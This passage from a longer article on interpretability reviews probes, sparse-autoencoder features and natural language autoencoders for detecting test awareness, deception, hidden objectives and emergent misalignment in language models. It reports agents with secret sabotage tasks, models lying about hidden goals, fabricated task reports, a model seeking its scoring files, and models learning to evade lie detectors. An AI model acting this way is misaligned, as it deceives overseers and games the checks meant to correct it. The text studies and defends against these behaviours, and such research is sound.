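| Benchmark | Ordinary use, formal | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark | Ordinary use, rewritten | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Casual | Test | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Casual | Ordinary use, formal | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Casual | Ordinary use, matched to the tests | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Feature 547 fires about as strongly on one kind of ordinary prompt as on casual tests, so it can't be a test detector. Feature 15800 was the only one the team could interpret. The tokens most closely tied to it include words for "statement" in English and Spanish, and it fires on tests in benchmark format but hardly at all on casual ones. It would miss a test disguised as a chat, which is when an investigator would most want to know whether the model had noticed.

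The best feature's cosine of 0.198 with the probe direction is not far above chance, since the best of 16,000 random directions in this model's 1,152 dimensions would reach about 0.12. If the features' directions were all at right angles, their squared cosines with the probe direction would add up to at most 1. The best feature would contribute 0.198², or about 0.04, so rebuilding the whole direction would take at least 26 features. Real feature directions overlap, so this count is only a rough guide.

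A state spread over many features can still be easy to detect. Suppose 25 independent features each have an average value half a standard deviation higher during tests. Each feature alone has an AUC of about 0.64, but their sum has an AUC of about 0.96. Someone inspecting the features one by one would find nothing convincing, even though a probe that adds them up would work well. To find such a state, an investigator should test groups of features instead of relying on a short list of top features, and should use prompts that vary purpose (test or real use) independently of format.

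The experiment on the 1B model is only weak evidence that test awareness is spread out in this way. The probe had an AUC of 0.680 on one dataset and 0.745 on the prompts that control for format. These figures are for the best of 25 layers, and the average over layers was below 0.5. The model may barely represent the difference between tests and ordinary use, in which case there was little for any feature to match.

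The probe direction may also have been poor. On Gemma 2 9B, a difference-in-means probe stayed near chance on a task where logistic regression scored at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues call the SAE results exploratory.

The evidence that a usable direction exists is better in larger models. Adding such a direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, depending on the direction's sign, while random directions had no such effect. An SAE study of a model that size would be more informative.

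### What raw activations now achieve

Raw-activation probes have improved since the early lie detectors, partly because researchers have trained them on more varied lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. To monitor an agent, they insert a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then compare the probe's scores for the agent's answers "Yes" and "No".

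The test used agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987 for detecting steps taken after the sabotage began, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The probe also needed far less compute.

A harder test used two models that both denied having the same secret goal, though researchers had trained only one of them to have it. The transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. A probe could in principle do this by recognizing which model it was reading, but in one evaluation it also distinguished a model's true goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997. Reading activations is most useful in cases like this, where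 no text monitor could tell the two denials apart.

A probe with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. False alarms also add up over a long run, as they do over a long prompt. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts of Gemini agents, so it detected signs of deception in the text, not in the Gemini agents' internal states.

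Activations can also predict deception before it happens. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. In some runs the agent reported the problem honestly, and in others it guessed or made up a file. The researchers averaged the activations from the steps before the agent committed to either course, and trained a detector to predict the outcome from these averages.

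The detector had an AUC of 0.894 when it used every earlier step and 0.904 when the researchers removed the last seven. Only runs with more than seven earlier steps can be scored the second way, so the small rise may reflect which runs were left. When the researchers started from the beginning of each run, the average AUC rose from 0.512 after one step to 0.800 after ten. This fits a signal that builds up as the agent runs into trouble, although some of the signal may come from the situation itself. If repeated failed searches often end in a made-up answer, a detector could predict deception by recognizing the failures. Comparing it with a predictor that reads only the text of those steps would show how much the activations add.

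Li and colleagues also steered the flagged runs toward the average honest activation. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have ended in deception, 121 (56.0%) became honest. But the detector had also flagged 48 honest runs, and 13 of those became deceptive. The labels describe what the agent did, so the study shows that activations can predict and influence deceptive behavior, but not that the agent intended to deceive.

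### Validating a feature on behavior

None of these newer detectors uses SAE features, so anyone who proposes a deception feature should compare it with a raw-activation probe on the same examples. The feature's label can be a reason to try it, but finding out whether it detects lies requires checking it against the model's behavior. The feature may only track vocabulary, like the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested.

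The party game could provide a better test if researchers varied the model's role as well as its answer and kept the rest of the transcript the same.

| Model's role | Says "I am a Liberal" | Says "I am a Fascist" |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Honest | Lie |
| Fascist Leader | Lie | Honest |

A feature that tracks lying should fire in the two cases marked as lies and stay inactive in the other two. If it fires in all four, it probably tracks the game. If it fires across a whole row, it tracks the role; if it fires down a whole column, it tracks the words. The model should write as many of the answers as possible itself, because reading someone else's lie may not involve the same internal state as telling one.

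If a feature passes, researchers should then test it on a different kind of lie, such as a false report about a failed task. They should set its threshold using honest runs of the same length as those it will monitor, and report how many lies it catches at that threshold. For test awareness, the equivalent check is to vary purpose and format separately, as Nayan and colleagues did.

Developers should repeat these checks if they use the detector to train the model. Cundy and Gleave used their raw-activation detector to help label training data, so lies it missed received a higher reward than the truth. With one reinforcement-learning method, detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies led to models that lied in more than 85% of their answers, mostly undetected. Detectors that caught more than 90% generally led to honest models. A low detector score after such training could mean that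 the model has become honest or that it has learned to lie in ways the detector misses. Developers can distinguish the two only by checking the model's answers separately.

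## Searching for problems nobody has labelled

An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so an investigator can look for features that behave unusually and work out afterwards what they mean. This may reveal a problem nobody expected, whereas a probe learns from labelled examples and can find only problems that someone has already thought of.

The search can still miss a problem if the concept is too rare in the SAE's training text to have a feature, or if nobody recognizes that the feature matters. Some searches start from a list of worrying concepts, such as deception, and watch the features that match. This is closer to using a probe, and it will mostly miss problems outside the list.

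### Comparing two models

To find out what a round of training changed, an investigator runs the same prompts through the model from before and after the training, and calculates the change in each feature's average value:

Δᵢ = average of fᵢ after training − average of fᵢ before training

The averages cover all the tokens in all the prompts. The investigator sorts the features by Δᵢ, reads the passages that activate those that rose or fell most, and forms a hypothesis about what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. The same calculation can compare two sets of prompts in one model. Such a comparison exposed the question marks in the harmful-intent data.

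The hypothesis then needs support from another method, such as steering, new behavioral tests or a search of the training data. With a million features, some will change by chance or for unimportant reasons, and a suggestive label makes it easy to mistake one of these changes for evidence of a problem.

Sorting by average change favors features that fire often. Suppose feature A fires on half of all tokens, and its typical value when active rises from 10 to 11. Its average rises from 5 to 5.5, so its Δ is 0.5. Feature B never fired before training and now fires with a value of 50 on one token in 1,000, so its Δ is 0.05. B's change is more striking, but B ranks far below A. A second ranking, by how much more often each feature fires than before, would put B near the top.

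Training on a subject also strengthens features for that subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) handles this by comparing two fine-tuned models, one trained on harmful data and the other on harmless data from the same domain. If both models were trained on medical questions, features for medicine should strengthen in both and largely cancel out when the two are compared.

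The SAE also has to reconstruct both models' activations accurately. If it does much worse on the second model, the most important change may be in the part it fails to reconstruct. After long training, it may be better to use a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but can learn one dictionary for both models.

### The toxic persona

This method's best-known success concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in general. For example, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

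Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's original training text. The search had four steps:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o and through nine versions of it that had become misaligned, and kept the 1,000 features whose average value rose most.
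2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers, using the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the passages on which those ten features fired most strongly.

Suppressing these ten features made the misaligned models behave better. The team had picked the features by their effect on the original GPT-4o, so this was a further test, although it used the same 44 prompts.

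The feature with the strongest effect fired on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm or satire. The team proposed that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such answers, including their other habits.

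Someone who studied only the fine-tuning data would probably have thought about cars or insecure code and missed the hypothesis about villains that the features suggested. Some evidence for this hypothesis doesn't depend on the SAE. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

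*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether the persona exists before the misalignment. It extracts the persona's directions before creating any misaligned model, then intervenes on them, using matched random directions as controls. It reports that the directions are a cause of the misalignment and not just a description of an already misaligned model.

### The feature as an early sign

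Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became more active well before the model misbehaved in tests.

| Bad data in the mixture | Share at which the feature clearly rose | Share at which tests showed misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5% | 75% |
| Subtly wrong health advice | 5% | 25% |

The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests. A feature found through one kind of misalignment can therefore give some warning of another.

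In the main comparison, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the aligned models had been trained on correct code and advice. An alarm for everyday use would also need to be tested on harmless data that might activate the feature, such as crime fiction.

The 44 prompts were chosen to bring out misbehavior that was already known. The team therefore tried the first step without them, ranking features only by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so a patient investigator could have found them by reading. Using steering to choose among the 100 would still have required a test for the right behavior.

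Wang and colleagues list other reasons this case was relatively easy. The misbehavior was common and easy for another model to grade, the fine-tuning was brief, and the data was so narrow that the persona was likely to be one of the largest changes. Still, they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler ways of finding directions in activations.

### A game with a hidden objective

In real audits nobody knows the right answer, so Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model with a secret objective and challenged others to discover it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly. A reward model grades answers during training, and a model trained on its mistaken grades can learn bad habits.

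The training had two stages, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which uses a version of the same model. The first stage trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might quickly notice the preference for chocolate, but the challenge was to find the single objective behind dozens of odd behaviours.

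Four teams investigated the original model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. The fourth could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

Features helped mainly by leading auditors to the relevant training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement that discusses the earlier experiments. An auditor who can read that data may not need features. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline in the game. Marks took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized.

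Later experiments with AI agents as auditors suggested that the SAE contributed even less. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but they failed with one trained without the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suggest that the successful SAE may have worked as a complicated form of semantic search. Auditors who have those documents can search them directly, and an SAE trained without them may lack the feature the auditors need.

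In their own version of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the SAE only on generic text. It had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented the bias of reward models. It did not reliably help the agents in any setup. Agents that could search only the first-stage documents often looked for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the second-stage data did worse, because they expected to find the cause there and spent most of their time on it.

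### Features in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from late in the model's development, after its initial training on text. They checked that the SAE also worked on other snapshots, then compared an early snapshot with the final model.

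Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehavior. One fired on false statements and invented terms, and another on machine-generated filler text. On one set of tests, the team measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have activated them. Feature values barely changed on ordinary documents, and the largest changes on ordinary chats were mostly in features related to formatting.

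The lists also included features for JSON punctuation, word fragments and C# code, so someone had to pick out the ones that mattered. Anthropic staff had rewritten the labels of all four features they highlighted. Rewriting may have made the labels more accurate, but it also let people's expectations influence the reading.

A feature for fake content might only reflect that the prompts look artificial, so Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations related to test awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even in the worst case, Anthropic measured no more misalignment than in Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Comparing snapshots revealed no features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic did not treat that as proof that the model had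 none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the same kind of comparison found nothing particularly concerning. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in training tasks that reward honesty, as the developers would have wanted. The comparison also revealed an unexplained increase, across many tests, in the activity of a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content.

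The Opus 4.6 audit also shows why a feature reading needs checking with a second method. A tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the team suspected a deliberate lie.

An attribution graph, which traces how features influence each other and the output, suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's answer. The deception features fired after the model had written 491. Anthropic concluded that the model had not planned to deceive but had recognized afterwards that its answer was misleading. The features were a good reason to investigate, but their labels alone suggested the wrong explanation for the answer.

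With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used features to monitor training on a larger scale. Most of the features matched a prepared list of concepts, but they still flagged some surprising cases. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be scored, which it eventually found. In another case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing fired as the model considered this workaround. The workaround was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

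These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a flag was worth following up. The flagged features also had no simple effect on behavior. Features related to breaking rules made rule-breaking more likely in some contexts but led the model to be cautious or refuse in others. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used feature values directly as a training signal.

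### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of features with a written explanation. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation x in place of one token's usual vector and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only this text and has to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the average of

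‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer x̂ is to x.

This error can be low even if z is false or unreadable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. During reinforcement learning, they also penalized the verbalizer for changing its writing style too much. Training on the summaries alone brought explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and the later training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

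The method helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The written explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka". An SAE feature for Russia began firing at the same point, on the word "next". The model still replied in Russian when the message said "champagne" instead of "vodka".

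This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from faint cues. The team suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and it later found such examples.

Editing an explanation can also test it. In one experiment, the system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. The result is useful evidence because the edit did not include the desired answer, but the setup was fragile and the original behavior did not appear in the public version of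 the model.

### Plausible but false explanations

NLA explanations contain false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

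A claim that the model suspects it is being tested is much harder to check than an invented quotation, which a reader can catch by looking at the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly, by changing how likely the model should be to suspect a test. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each answer and counted the answer as test-aware if any explanation described a test.

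In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of answers were test-aware by this measure. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the team tried it. The rate is useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test. On a blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, probably because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long answer.

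NLAs did better than SAEs in the auditing game. Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, while those without one found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA's training text did not include the documents about the fictional study. An NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the first-stage documents, because plain search already worked well there.

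Two details make the result harder to interpret. The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the fictional study and could have mentioned reward-model bias partly from memory rather than from the activation. Either source would help an auditor find the motive, but only information read from the activation would show what the model was representing at that token. Running the same verbalizer on activations from a normal model would help separate the two sources.

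### What a fixed dictionary still offers

An SAE feature is the result of a simple calculation, so it is less likely than the verbalizer's text to contain made-up details. The same activation always gives the same feature values, whereas the verbalizer samples its words and can produce different text each time. Fixed features therefore make it easier to count events, compare snapshots and set a threshold. Each feature also comes with passages that a reader can check and a direction that a researcher can ablate. Its label can still be wrong, but the label is one short description that people can test repeatedly.

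Features also take much less compute than NLA explanations. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of NLA explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took 16 GPUs a day and a half.

Researchers can use features to scan many transcripts, then use an NLA to explain selected tokens in the flagged ones. Agreement between the two methods is only moderately reassuring, because both read the same activations. The faulty translations were more convincing evidence because they came from the training data.

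### Finding suspects or removing a known one

Researchers disagree about whether discovery is the main reason to build such tools. Nanda wrote in the discussion of the harmful-intent study that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. His team at Google DeepMind still saw promise in using SAEs to debug mysterious failures. Another participant compared SAEs to clustering methods, which can suggest patterns without revealing a model's true components. They thought it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand.

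Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding unanticipated problems. He thought most of the value comes from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". In this case, the investigator already knows what might be wrong but can't collect examples that would let a probe detect it.

Suppose one model reports what it believes and another reports what it thinks the user believes. Both give the same answer whenever the user is right and the models know it. If the people who label the training data share the user's beliefs, no labelled example separates honesty from flattery. Someone who understood the features behind the answers might still tell the two models apart.

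Marks's practical example is the profession classifier that relies on gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, more of the same data can't show the classifier which difference matters. A person who knows that gender is the false cue can read the feature labels and remove the gender features, without any examples of male nurses or female professors. Marks considers this removal the impressive part, since he isn't sure that features are needed to discover the cue.

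The evidence for this use is thin. Deleting gendered words also works well on the profession task, and Marks accepts that this makes him less confident about harder cases. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. That objection is strong for professions, because someone could find biographies of male nurses, but weaker for honesty on questions no human can answer, because nobody can supply the correct labels.

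The use that Marks favors also requires more accurate features than a search for hypotheses does. A misleading feature in a search wastes some time, but a later experiment can expose it. If no data can separate the intended behavior from the unwanted one, an investigator who removes the wrong features, or misses some of the right ones, may be unable to detect the mistake from outside the model. Absorption and labels that don't match what a feature responds to are therefore more serious problems for Marks's use.

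Researchers could test that use by creating data that separates the two behaviors and hiding it from the investigators. The investigators would read the features and choose which to remove, and the researchers would score the result on the hidden data. Other teams should get the same information and try simpler methods, such as deleting words or rewriting the training examples.
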